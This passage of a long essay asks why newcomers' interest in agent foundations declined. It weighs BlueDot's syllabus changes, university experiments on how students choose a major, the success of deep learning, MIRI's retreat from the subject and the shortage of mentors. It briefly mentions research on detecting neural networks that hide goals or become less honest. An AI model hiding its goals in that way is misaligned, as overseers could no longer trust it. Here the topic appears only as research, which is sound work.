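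Newcomers can also take a syllabus as evidence of what experienced researchers consider serious. Someone with five hours a week cannot evaluate dozens of research agendas, so it is reasonable to trust the designer's selection. The same founder thought that a field forms when people think about a problem within roughly the same framework, and that a course is an excellent way to give them one. The founder meant this as an argument for running courses, and it is a good one, because people with a shared framework can understand and criticise each other's work. But the founder also acknowledged that anyone who designs a curriculum presents the field's problems as they personally see them, so a designer who leaves out agent foundations teaches newcomers a view of the field that omits it.

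Some participants' comments suggest that their ideas of the field came largely from what the course covered. In *Thread*, Clifford asked people who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals what they had learned. One said they now knew the vocabulary, the main threats and the rough approaches well enough to fit new facts "into existing taxonomies". Another had a much better sense of what people in alignment were working on. A third had hoped for more arguments about whether AI threatens human existence, and said the course had not changed their mind much because it contained so few. These comments came from a handful of people who chose to write.

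Graduates who become teachers can then pass on the same picture. The facilitator whose cohort chose agent foundations in early 2023 had taken the course in 2021. In 2022, according to BlueDot Impact, the organisers had trouble finding enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people they knew. They later recruited "Teaching Fellows", who lead five to ten courses each. A fellow can tell many newcomers about agent foundations even when it is not on the syllabus, but only if the fellow has studied it. However, Jones reports that one facilitator thought the techniques in the June 2024 course did not help people address the fundamental problems of alignment.

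This third influence works slowly. BlueDot first ran its course without an agent foundations session in 2024, so people who took that version could not have taught others before then. If interest fell between 2021 and 2023, new facilitators' ignorance of the subject was not the reason.

### What BlueDot's 2022 course changed

The best evidence that the course affected careers comes from BlueDot's follow-up of the people it accepted in 2022, published as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). Of 342 people, 18 were working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them. By early 2024, 123 (36%, though BlueDot reports 37%) were working on it about full-time.

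To establish where people started, BlueDot looked at the CVs, experience and career plans in their applications. To find out where they ended up, it searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and sent former participants a survey in January 2024. It then divided the 105 additional people into two groups:

- 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.
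- 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. BlueDot credits the course with their change of direction, based on their original plans and their survey answers.

BlueDot says in its analysis that "most" of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, but it counts all 20 in its conclusion.

The estimate also lacks a comparison group. ChatGPT appeared during those two years, and the number of technical AI safety jobs grew quickly, so some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway. The estimate could also be too low, since some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without the course. BlueDot could have followed the 108 applicants it did not accept, although they would have been an imperfect comparison because BlueDot had accepted the people it thought most promising. It also had no reliable record of who had attended the 2022 sessions or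 done the reading.

Even if the figure of 20 is accurate, it concerns whether people chose to work on AI safety, not which subject they chose within it. BlueDot does not report how many of the 123 went into theory. These participants had about 40 minutes of core reading on agent foundations, but measuring its effect on their careers would require a similar group without that reading.

The follow-up makes it more believable that courses affected which subjects people chose. If a part-time course changed the careers of even 10 or 15 people out of 342, a course could probably also change which alignment problem some people work on, which is usually a smaller decision. Agent foundations may be an exception, because a programmer may need years of mathematics to work on it but can move into interpretability with skills they already have.

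### Experiments with students' choice of subject

Universities offer better evidence, because some of them assign subjects to students in ways that are close to random.

At the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, first-year students write a substantial paper in business, economics or law before they choose a major. They rank the three fields, but the university assigns each field to a third of every discussion group, and more students want business than it has places for. Whether a student who ranked business first got it depended on the rest of the group's rankings and on a processing order that students didn't know. In *Exposure to Academic Fields and College Major Choice*, Fricke, Grogger and Steinmayr compared 3,229 students who had all ranked business first, economics second and law third. Writing an economics paper raised the share who majored in economics by 2.7 percentage points,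 from about 5% to about 8%. Writing a law paper raised the share who majored in law by 1.6 points, although this result was less robust.

The study also shows why comparing people who chose what to study is risky. When Fricke and colleagues included all 9,249 students, many of whom had asked for economics, writing an economics paper appeared to raise the share of economics majors by 13.5 points. That is five times the effect they found when assignment was close to random. Most of the larger figure reflects students who already preferred economics. Comparing the cohorts that chose BlueDot's optional agent foundations session in 2023 with those that chose governance would have the same problem.

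Paper topics that the public does not associate with economics raised the share of economics majors by nearly 4 points. Typical topics, such as monetary policy, had no positive effect and may have put students off. Fricke and colleagues concluded that students were learning that economics was broader than they had thought. This result supports the case against omitting theory. A newcomer who believes that AI safety consists of experiments on language models might learn more about the breadth of the field from an hour on agent foundations than from another hour on interpretability.

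The United States Military Academy at West Point provided a larger experiment. Second-year students there take American politics, economics, geography and philosophy. The academy randomly assigns most of them to take two of these courses in the autumn, when they have to choose a major, and the other two in the spring. Patterson, Pope and Feudo (2023), in *Timing Matters*, studied 8,777 of these students. On average, about 5.5% chose the major that matched a given course if they took it in the autumn, compared with 2.6% if they took it in the spring. The deadline for choosing fell between 29 September and 11 October, depending on the year, so a few weeks of classes roughly doubled the share. About half of the effect lasted until graduation.

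The effect differed by subject. Economics and geography each gained about 5 points, and American politics gained 1.6. Philosophy, arguably the closest of the four to agent foundations, gained only 0.6, and that gain had disappeared by graduation.

All the students eventually took all four courses, so Patterson and colleagues measured only the effect of timing. Even students who did badly in a course and rated it poorly were more likely to choose the matching major if they took it in the autumn. The researchers therefore favour an explanation based on availability bias, in which people overvalue the options that come to mind most easily.

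If this explanation is right, agent foundations used to be well placed for recruitment, because it came in week 6 or 7, shortly before participants chose a project. But availability bias also makes the omission easier to undo. Someone who reads about agent foundations on a fellowship's website while deciding where to apply has it fresh in mind, whatever their course covered months earlier.

The nearest comparison for a subject missing altogether is the spread of computer science courses through Maryland high schools. Because schools introduced the courses at different times, *Computer Science for All?* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2024) could separate their effect from students' existing interests. Taking a course raised students' likelihood of declaring a computer science major by 10 percentage points and of completing a degree in it by 5 percentage points. The direction of the effect is relevant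 to AI safety, but its size is not, because a high school course involves far more teaching than a single session.

These results apply only partly to AI safety courses. Fricke and colleagues point out that economics is close to business, and that a student who planned to study English would probably respond less. Agent foundations may be far from the interests of a newcomer who came to work with language models. University students also have to choose a major, whereas newcomers can try several subjects or leave the field. But all St. Gallen students attended economics lectures whichever paper they wrote, and all West Point students took every course. Both experiments therefore measured the effect of more or better-timed contact with a subject, and never encountering the subject could have a larger effect.

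A badly placed session can also reduce interest in a subject. Maryland Population Research Center's *Pope on how majors get chosen* reports that the West Point researchers also found students were about 10% less likely to major in a subject if their class met at 7:30 in the morning. In late 2022, agent foundations shared a late session with governance and careers, when attendance was probably falling and people had little time for difficult mathematics. Some participants may have left that session less interested in theory. If so, dropping agent foundations would have reduced interest in theory by less than the average result from the universities suggests.

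### Could half an hour of reading matter?

When agent foundations was last a compulsory topic, it had at most about half an hour of core reading. It is reasonable to doubt that so little reading could decide what anyone worked on.

Brief contact with a subject can have a large effect on whether students pursue it. In *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, Porter and Serra randomly selected four of ten introductory economics classes at Southern Methodist University in Texas. Two successful women who had majored in economics there visited these classes and spoke for 15 minutes each time about their studies and careers. Women in the selected classes became 8 percentage points more likely to major in economics, from a starting level of 9%, while men were unaffected.

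Four classes is a small sample, so the true effect could be quite different. Porter and Serra concluded that the effect came from inspiration rather than new information about jobs, so their study is little evidence of what a 15-minute article can do. It better supports the idea that facilitators matter, since an hour's discussion with someone who loves agent foundations is more like one of these visits. If BlueDot wanted more theorists, a short talk by a working theorist might do more than restoring the old reading list.

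The half hour could also matter because agent foundations is so small. The head-count of organisations found 12 people working on it in 2021 and 8 in 2025. Suppose that a session on the subject leads one participant in 200 to pursue it who would otherwise have done something else:

342 participants × 1/200 ≈ 2 people

1,000 participants × 1/200 = 5 people

Five extra researchers a year would double a field of eight in less than two years, if there were jobs for them. But an effect of half a percentage point would be almost impossible to detect in a survey. Even with more than 3,000 students, the St. Gallen estimate could easily be off by 2.5 points in either direction.

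This is the best reply to the objection, but it supports only a modest claim. If omitting theory diverted one newcomer in 200, it may have done real damage to agent foundations, but it could not have lowered the share of newcomers interested in theory by 10 or 20 points.

### Would likely theorists have found the subject anyway?

Another objection is that the people most likely to become theorists never depended on the course. When AGI Safety Fundamentals began, some researchers told its founders that anybody serious could already learn from the original papers and posts. One founder, who later described this criticism, thought it plausible that people who learned this way would become successful researchers. They also seem especially suited to theory, which involves spending days alone with mathematics books. If most future theorists learn this way, changing the syllabus affects few of them.

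This was a stronger objection in 2021 than it is now. Most early participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied. By 2024, BlueDot was advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit and other sites, and Jones calculated that LinkedIn advertisements cost about £228 per accepted applicant. People who apply through a LinkedIn advertisement are less likely to have spent months reading the Alignment Forum, so the course has more influence over what they know. They are probably also less likely to want a career in mathematical theory, so fewer of them would have become theorists even if the course had covered it.

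Course content can also influence people who are already interested in a subject. At West Point, the timing of a course had about twice as large an effect on students who had expressed interest in the subject before they arrived. This estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that interested students were harder to influence.

Long and Takahashi (2026), in *Can Curricular Reform Close the STEM Gender Gap?*, give clearer evidence for the same point. They studied a science-focused college in the United States that redesigned its compulsory introduction to computer science in 2006, moving the emphasis from programming technique to practical applications and the subject's value to society. They found that the reform made women 12.1 points more likely to major in computer science, relative to men. Most of the change came from women who already intended to major in it when they were admitted.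 Before the reform, these women were 22.9 points less likely than similar men to follow through, and afterwards the gap was negligible. There was little evidence that the reform drew in women who had planned to study something else.

The college also introduced separate tracks for experienced students and beginners, research placements, and trips to a conference, so the new content may not explain the whole result. Still, the result suggests that the people affected by BlueDot's omission may have been forum readers already curious about agent foundations, rather than newcomers who had never heard of it. These readers may have spent eight weeks on other subjects with people who never mentioned agent foundations, and left planning to do interpretability.

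### How a small fall could grow

Participants also influence courses. BlueDot Impact says it continually adapts its curriculum to feedback. In the June 2024 course, participants saw AI control as the less relevant part of its session, and BlueDot considered dropping it. Jones's other reasons were that there were few good readings, later sessions did not build on it, and people could easily learn it afterwards. BlueDot's current course still covers control, so courses don't always drop a subject after poor feedback. But if poor feedback makes them more likely to, a fall in interest can lead a course to drop a subject, which can reduce interest further.

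Suppose that something outside the courses, such as progress in language models, lowers interest in theory by 10 percentage points. Designers respond by teaching less of it, and interest falls by another 10k points, where k is a number between 0 and 1. That fall leads to another cut, which lowers interest by k times as much again, and so on:

10 + 10k + 10k² + 10k³ + … = 10 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.3, the total is about 14 points, of which about 4 come from the feedback loop. If k is 0.8, the total is 50 points, of which 40 come from the loop. The loop's share of the total is always equal to k. Courses could have both caused the decline and followed it, so it may be wrong to ask which they did, and it is more useful to ask how large k is.

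A high k also needs time to have its full effect. Between late 2021 and March 2024 the treatment of agent foundations changed three times. If each change was one turn of the loop, interest would have fallen this far:

| Stage | k = 0.3 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original fall | 10 points | 10 points |
| After one change | 13 | 18 |
| After two changes | 13.9 | 24.4 |
| After three changes | 14.2 | 29.5 |
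| With unlimited time | 14.3 | 50 |

Even with k at 0.8, then, the loop would have produced a total fall of about 30 points, not 50, by the time the subject disappeared. After that BlueDot had nothing left to cut, so any further fall would have had to come from something else, such as facilitators who didn't know the subject, other groups copying the syllabus, or a loss of mentors.

The university studies allow a rough estimate of k, which depends on how readily designers cut a subject when interest falls and how much further interest falls when they cut it. Suppose a 10-point fall in interest would certainly lead BlueDot to remove agent foundations, and removing it would lower interest by another 3 points, about the size of the effects at St. Gallen and West Point. Then k would be 3/10, or 0.3. If the 10-point fall raised the chance of removal by only 50 percentage points, the expected further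 fall would be 1.5 points and k would be 0.15.

For k to reach 0.8, theory would have to be certain to be removed, and its removal would have to lower interest by 8 points. That is as large as the effect of Porter and Serra's role models, which seems too much for half an hour of reading and part of a discussion. Even the 3-point figure may be too high, since St. Gallen students spend months on a paper. But it could also be too low, because a far larger share of newcomers may be open to theory than St. Gallen's business students were to economics, so more of them could lose interest.

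The formula does not depend on what started the decline. If BlueDot removed agent foundations for teaching reasons while interest was still steady, the removal would have caused the whole fall that followed. But if removal lowers interest by about 3 points, that fall would also be about 3 points, unless the loss of interest then spread through facilitators, other courses or the supply of mentors.

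## The case that deep learning and short timelines changed both

If newcomers' interest in theory fell before the courses dropped it, something outside the courses must have started the decline. The most likely cause is the progress of large neural networks, which gave researchers real systems to experiment on and led many to believe that little time was left for slower work. Course designers and newcomers could both see this progress, so both could have turned away from theory without influencing each other.

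### Something to experiment on

When MIRI published its first agent foundations agenda in 2014, nobody knew how developers would build very capable AI. It made sense to study idealised agents, because any such AI would presumably have to form beliefs, make choices and reason about itself. Researchers also had few systems they could usefully test alignment methods on.

Paul Christiano, who had written several agent foundations papers, then began to plan around "prosaic AGI", meaning human-level AI that developers build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo (2026) concludes in *What just happened?* that events have vindicated this idea, because developers have come much closer to such AI mainly by making neural networks larger.

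These networks don't resemble the agents in the theory. In the $5 and $10 puzzle, the designer gives the agent a goal (money) and a rule for choosing (search for proofs). Nobody writes either into a language model, so researchers have to find out after training what it is inclined to do, and a theorem about the proof-searching agent helps them little with that.

Experiments also produced results that anyone could see. When OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on human feedback, people preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Newcomers could find nothing similar in agent foundations. But Ngo points out that someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same work. The result made experiments attractive, but it didn't show that they could prevent an AI takeover.

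Doubts about agent foundations are older than ChatGPT. In 2017 a grant-maker reviewed MIRI's attempts to describe ideal reasoning completely and found no case of anyone using such a description to design or repair a real AI system. The grant-maker estimated that, even if the work reached maturity, it had about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers align the first advanced AI, or about 10% after allowing for what other research could do. Much of that chance depended on advanced AI turning out to be unlike the machine learning of 2017. Each success of large neural networks made this less likely, so anyone who started with the same odds should have become more doubtful.

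Nobody has shown how to get from the theory to a trained network. This is a more serious problem than the theory's sometimes assuming unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent and the world. Mathematicians who study neural networks make similar assumptions. For example, the theorem that a network can approximate almost any function sets no limit on the network's size. And Demski and Garrabrant wrote about Emmy because they wanted to remove the boundary.

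### Short timelines and slow research

Short timelines would count against agent foundations even if the theory applied perfectly to neural networks. A theory can only help if researchers finish it and developers adopt it before building the AI it is meant for.

Suppose that an experimental project needs two years to produce something useful and a theory needs ten. New language models then persuade a researcher that AI will arrive sooner:

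| | Experiment (2 years) | Theory (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing in time, before the change | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of finishing in time, after it | 80% | 20% |
| Share of its expected value lost | 16% | 67% |

Both projects lose value, but the theory project loses about four times as large a share of its value, even before counting the time a newcomer would need to learn the mathematics.

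Estimates this short were once unusual. Ngo remembers Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, arguing in 2019 for timelines of about six years, and thinks hardly anyone else at the company was sympathetic. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll, and their median estimate was nine years. The mean was 14.6, but one person had answered 52. The majority of respondents expected AGI in under ten years, which would be too soon for a theory that needed another decade.

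Short timelines also strengthen the argument from deep learning. If advanced AI comes soon, developers will probably build it with methods like today's, so it is less likely to be a new kind of AI that fits the theory better.

However, the estimates are uncertain, and governments might slow AI development, so it is reasonable for the field as a whole to keep some people on research that would be useful only if AI takes longer than expected. But an individual newcomer who expects AGI in five years and is deciding how to spend the next three may still prefer experiments.

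### MIRI's withdrawal

MIRI moved away from agent foundations in stages, starting years before BlueDot dropped the subject. In early 2017 it shifted much of its effort to new research that needed engineers. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that "haste is essential" and that many of its staff were somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but it now thought that good software engineers could also help by building programs to test the researchers' intuitions.

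While the rest of the field studied neural networks, MIRI hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains these networks by adjusting their numbers in small steps. It thought AI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align. It also decided to keep its results private by default, so newcomers could learn little from the new work. Other MIRI researchers continued to study agents like Emmy.

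In December 2020 MIRI stopped treating the 2017 programme as its main effort. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it, partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory.

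The attempt to replace gradient descent failed, but MIRI's work on agent foundations continued. MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames among the year's most interesting public results. One of SPAR's projects later used infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

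MIRI (2024) says that its move to policy and communications began in 2023, though the move is often dated to 2024, when MIRI announced the new strategy. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than expected. The agent foundations researchers left, and in mid-2024 a commenter on a MIRI newsletter complained that they still had no institutional home.

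At each stage, MIRI's leaders worried about running out of time. They did not conclude that neural networks had made theories of agency irrelevant, and they were pessimistic about most of the alternatives too. MIRI's history is therefore good evidence that short timelines pushed people away from slow research, but it does little to show that deep learning had discredited those theories.

A researcher formerly employed by MIRI argued in an online comment that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people took this to mean that any approach like agent foundations was doomed. The researcher thought MIRI's extreme pessimism also sapped motivation, because if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so people might as well assume it was wrong. The researcher blamed MIRI for being badly organised and paying too little attention to earlier research, but called the broad aims of agent foundations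 essential to any serious approach to alignment.

This is one insider's impression, offered without a survey to support it. But it is plausible, because newcomers who are influenced by a syllabus may also be influenced by a theory's best-known supporters. If they did conclude that agent foundations had failed, they went further than some people at MIRI would have. In a comment on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that a separate research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

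### What the order of events proves

The main dates are:

| Date | AI and MIRI | Agent foundations in the course |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | MIRI turns to engineering-heavy research | – |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3; MIRI begins to scale back | – |
| Late 2021 | – | Half of week 6 |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | A third of week 7 |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Optional session |
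| Rest of 2023 | MIRI moves towards policy and communications | Course not running |
| March 2024 | – | None |

BlueDot removed agent foundations from its syllabus in March 2024, so the removal cannot explain why MIRI began to scale back in 2020, or any loss of interest among newcomers before that March. Earlier cuts to the syllabus could at most have contributed to that loss.

The dates also make it hard to argue that the course simply followed deep learning or MIRI. Ngo gave agent foundations half a week about a year after Soares wrote of failure, and more than a year after GPT-3. Ngo also knew what neural networks could do, having been an engineer at DeepMind and, by the time of an interview a few months later, a researcher at OpenAI (Filan, 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). If someone with that background still thought the subject deserved a place, the success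 of deep learning did not force course designers to drop it.

GPT-4 came too late to explain most of the cuts. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Ngo says the round in which agent foundations became optional started that February. GPT-4 could have influenced only the last cut, which removed the optional session. Earlier language models could have influenced all the cuts, but so could the other reasons BlueDot and its critics gave, such as lack of time or the skills that employers wanted.

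Even if interest in theory was already falling when courses dropped it, dropping it could have made the decline worse. Suppose language models alone would have reduced the share of newcomers interested in theory from 30% to 20%, and the change in courses then reduced it to 17%. The order of events would be the same if the change had no effect and the share stayed at 20%. That order is enough to rule out the change as the cause of a decline that began earlier, but we can't tell from it how much the change added.

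### Did theory about neural networks grow?

A better test is to compare different kinds of theory. If deep learning made idealised agents seem irrelevant, theorists should have moved to neural networks. Short timelines should have discouraged slow theory of every kind. A course that dropped only agent foundations would have had little direct effect on the rest:

| Explanation | Theory about neural networks | Theory of idealised agents |
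|---|---|---|
| Success of deep learning | Grows | Shrinks |
| Short timelines | Shrinks, unless it gives quick results | Shrinks |
| Omission from the course | Little direct effect | Shrinks |

Theory about neural networks does seem to have grown. One example is singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how networks learn. Its researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a network's current solution is. UK AISI asks whether changes in this measure could be used to detect when a network switches from one kind of solution to another during training, or even when it becomes more or less honest. Several of the papers it cites on the subject date from 2025. According to Resolution, a new nonprofit, the research group Timaeus has applied the theory to models with billions of parameters, and its head of research, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post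 in pure mathematics for this work.

The theory of debate has also become more closely tied to training. A proof that honesty wins a debate usually describes an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy. The proof is of little use if training never reaches that equilibrium, so UK AISI wants learning theorists to find ways to check whether training has come close enough to it. It also wants protection against the small fraction of cases that the guarantee for prover-estimator debate doesn't cover. In work on heuristic arguments, Wu and colleagues published their method for wide random networks in 2026. Resolution reports that the Alignment Research Center is expanding.

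Resolution itself is the largest sign of growth. Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus founded it under the name Sequent, and Clark (2026) covered its June launch in *Import AI 461*. Resolution aims to raise $100–150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Even 40 would be five times the eight agent foundations researchers in the 2025 headcount. But these are plans, and the staff will include engineers and experimenters. The founders were already working on alignment, so creating the organisation did not by itself add any theorists to the field.

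Resolution's founders think that superintelligence may be only a few years away, but this has not put them off theory. They hope to use partial results on existing systems instead of waiting for a complete theory, and they expect AI to do much of the research. They point to AI's recent progress in mathematics, including its disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. They also expect proofs to help them tell good AI-generated research from bad. If they are right, theory no longer has to take as long as it did in 2020, and the timelines argument applies only to theory that stays slow.

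The theory of idealised agents has not shrunk steadily, though. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces a group of five, including Demski and Garrabrant, who will continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team. They will work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, and plan to hire interns and junior researchers later. Most of the named members are experienced researchers, so the team is weak evidence about newcomers' interest, but it does show that an organisation built around modern AI can still support work on the subject.

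Gillen partly accepts the timelines argument, agreeing that agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Gillen also considers slowing AI development a higher priority. Gillen's team is continuing anyway, because the knowledge could matter later and its members find the questions interesting. The team also hopes AI will speed up its research. A newcomer with short timelines could likewise choose to work on agent foundations.

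The comparison fits the deep-learning explanation better than short timelines alone. But the evidence consists of new organisations, plans and papers, and includes no yearly count of theorists. Funding could also explain some of the growth, since UK AISI's alignment team ran a £30 million research fund. And most of the evidence concerns established researchers, who did not need an introductory course to discover a subject.

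The evidence on newcomers is less clear. MATS's autumn 2026 theory track leans towards neural networks, while SPAR's few theoretical projects lean towards idealised agents. The numbers are too small to show which kind of theory newcomers prefer. But singular learning theory reached MATS without having its own session in BlueDot's course, so a subject can attract mentors and have places for newcomers without being on the main syllabus.

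### Whether agent foundations still matters for neural networks

Some researchers think that the field gave up on agent foundations too early. Despite the doubts in the 2022 syllabus, Ngo now calls agent foundations the only part of alignment that consistently aims at new scientific concepts. Ngo thinks that Christiano and MIRI both assumed the main reason to understand intelligence was to build a safe AI from scratch, and that they overlooked the possibility that developers would build AI without understanding it and researchers would then use a theory of intelligence to align it. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, but engineers still used thermodynamics to improve them.

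There is some precedent in alignment. Early theorists argued that a trained system could acquire goals that differ from its training objective. UK AISI now asks researchers to look for a measurable sign that a neural network is hiding such a goal. Gillen adds that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never observed, but that AI developers cannot. Tests on current models may not reveal how a much more capable system will behave after it has modified itself or interacted with other AI systems.

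An early contributor to agent foundations disagreed in a comment on the opening part of *What just happened?*. The commenter wrote that the field has little connection to aligning the AIs that developers are building now, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". This criticism carries some weight because the commenter loves the work and had reason to defend it. Another commenter thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, but admitted that some fields have never yielded such simple theories.

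Other defenders, who rely less on an eventual breakthrough, argue that experiments might be enough to align AI at about the human level but fail for much more intelligent systems, and that policy could provide time to prepare for those systems. They also doubt that moving mathematicians into machine learning would help much, because good mathematicians are not always good at machine learning. These are reasonable grounds for keeping some people on agent foundations, but they don't show that it should attract as large a share of newcomers as it once did.

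Anyone who used ChatGPT could see why experiments on language models looked promising, but the case for theory took more explaining. When BlueDot dropped theory, it also dropped Ngo's discussion of whether the theory was relevant to deep learning, so newcomers had to look elsewhere for that case. Deep learning could therefore have been the main reason interest fell, while the omission made newcomers less likely to question the shift away from theory.

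## The case that mentors and posts were too few

A newcomer who found the case for agent foundations convincing still needed someone to work with, and eventually someone to pay them. Both became harder to find from 2023. Newcomers may therefore have stayed interested in theory but gone into experimental work because it had more places.

### Why theory needs mentors

A beginner running an experiment gets some feedback without any help, such as whether the code works and whether the model's score rises. In agent foundations, much of the work is figuring out what to ask. MATS wants theory applicants who can tolerate problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work".

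Checking the proofs doesn't solve this, since a correct theorem can be useless. Demski's stream at MATS rates applicants roughly by philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. A good mathematician without philosophical skill might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are worthwhile, and a mentor can supply some of that judgement.

Progress is also hard to judge from outside. In a 2023 dialogue about the future of agent foundations, one of three participants argued that much of science advances through small groups that spend years building very specific knowledge. Their partial results look unimpressive to outsiders, who can't easily tell such a group from one on the wrong track. A newcomer choosing a mentor has the same difficulty.

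Some of what a theorist needs to know is common knowledge among alignment researchers but easy for others to miss. The dialogue's example was that a trained system need not adopt its training score as its goal. Someone thinking alone could build a whole research programme on wrongly assuming that it will. One participant thought that many promising young people were wasting their energy redoing work that others had already done.

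Empirical mentors can also share the work more easily. In the largest empirical stream at MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects in the first week, and fellows try some out before choosing. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows. A theorist with few colleagues can't offer such a wide choice of projects. The hours per fellow are similar, though. Demski offers each fellow an hour a week plus a two-hour group meeting, which is at least as much as many empirical mentors offer.

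### Agent foundations mentors at MATS

MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" when the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran it. SERI MATS (2022) lists 17 mentors for the winter cohort, and SERI MATS (2023) lists 15 for the following summer. Classifying mentors as working on agent foundations takes some judgement, so the table separates the clear cases from the arguable ones.

| MATS cohort | Mentors | Clearly agent foundations | Arguable |
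|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 17 | Kosoy, Soares, Wentworth | Armstrong, Critch, Hebbar |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | Wentworth | Hebbar |
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 | Kosoy | Oesterheld |
| Summer 2026 | About 100 | Demski, possibly others | – |

The clear cases fell from three of 17 (18%) to one of 23 (4%) within about a year. With the arguable ones included, the number fell from six to two. The first two lists come from calls for applications, so the final line-ups may have differed, and not everyone listed took fellows. A MATS organiser later wrote that Ngo, who was on the winter 2022–23 list, had declined to supervise anyone after the training phase.

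Theory in the broad sense declined less. The winter 2023–24 mentors also included Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who work on singular learning theory, and David Dalrymple, who works on formal guarantees for AI systems. There were still several mentors for newcomers who wanted to do mathematics, but only one or two for those who wanted to study idealised agents.

That winter MATS received 429 applications and accepted 63 people. In its retrospective, MATS called mentor time its limiting constraint, and 95% of the mentors it surveyed said that another fellow would have slowed their own projects. But MATS also lacked the money to admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so at least some of the shortage of places was due to funding.

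About a quarter of the fellows (15 people) said that without MATS they would probably have done alignment research alone, with no mentor. So a lack of mentors doesn't stop everyone, and some newcomers may have carried on with theory by themselves. Lists of programmes and organisations would miss most of them.

### The end of MIRI's team

MIRI's agent foundations researchers lost their jobs around the end of June 2024. MIRI had first considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding.

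Demski described the aftermath that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. MIRI's decision process had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year. Applying for grants and jobs had taken up more since, but no funding had come through. Demski set up a page on Patreon, a website for regular donations, without expecting it to be the main source of income. One supporter signed up for $500 a month, and readers urged Demski to offer tiers of $5,000 or $10,000 in case anyone wanted to pay a full salary.

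Demski had to ask for donations despite having co-written the core reading on agent foundations in Ngo's course, and despite advice from people inside and outside MIRI to carry on with the same research. Newcomers had reason to find this discouraging, since they could hardly count on a salary if someone so established had to ask for donations.

MIRI had also given younger researchers a place to work. In 2024 a MATS organiser regretted that MIRI had not continued the "empirical agent foundations" work of five people, including Hebbar and Gillen. This work used experiments to study questions about agency, so its loss also left newcomers who wanted to do both theory and experiments with one less option.

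Some observers hoped that the team would do better on its own, because funders who disliked MIRI's politics could support it. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for money on behalf of several former team members but received relatively little, and those members went on applying separately. Demski worked independently and became a MATS mentor, studying when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Demski and Garrabrant did not work for the same employer again until they joined Resolution's new team in 2026, about two years after leaving MIRI.

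The break-up helped newcomers in one way. Demski felt burned out by MIRI's secrecy and thought it slowed research by cutting off feedback. After leaving, Demski began holding some research calls that anyone could join. Demski's AI Safety Camp projects and MATS stream also let newcomers take part, though one person could supervise only a few people.

### Reverse MATS

The participants in the 2023 dialogue had seen the shortage before MIRI's team left. They asked what they would do for agent foundations with two capable staff and $500,000. One answer was Reverse MATS, which would make junior people research assistants to experienced academics, such as information theorists or complexity scientists. Many junior people had read a lot about alignment but had no mentor, while many academics had useful skills but knew nothing about alignment and would never attend a programme like MATS. Each pair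 would look for a connection between the academic's field and alignment, and might end up with a new research agenda.

The junior person could teach the academic, for example, the difference between a training score and a learned goal, and the academic would already know how to do research. If the placement worked, it would give a newcomer a supervisor and the field another senior researcher.

Another participant agreed with the aim but doubted that junior researchers should be central to it. Finding the right academics would take workshops, conferences and personal contacts, and some might become absorbed in puzzles about agency unrelated to AI risk. A third thought that money wouldn't persuade academics, who would need to see that the problem was interesting, that they could make progress on it, and that their own methods applied. There was no good introduction to send them, and one suggestion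 was a course on agent foundations, broadly defined, similar to BlueDot's.

Murfet, who appears in the dialogue as a senior researcher in a field close to alignment, is an encouraging precedent because he was a MATS mentor by that winter. But he seems to have already had some interest in alignment, and the participants expected approaching researchers cold to be much harder. Iliad, a nonprofit for mathematical alignment research, has since advertised for someone to build relationships with researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science. That is closer to the second participant's approach than to Reverse MATS, because Iliad aims to bring people into its own programmes.

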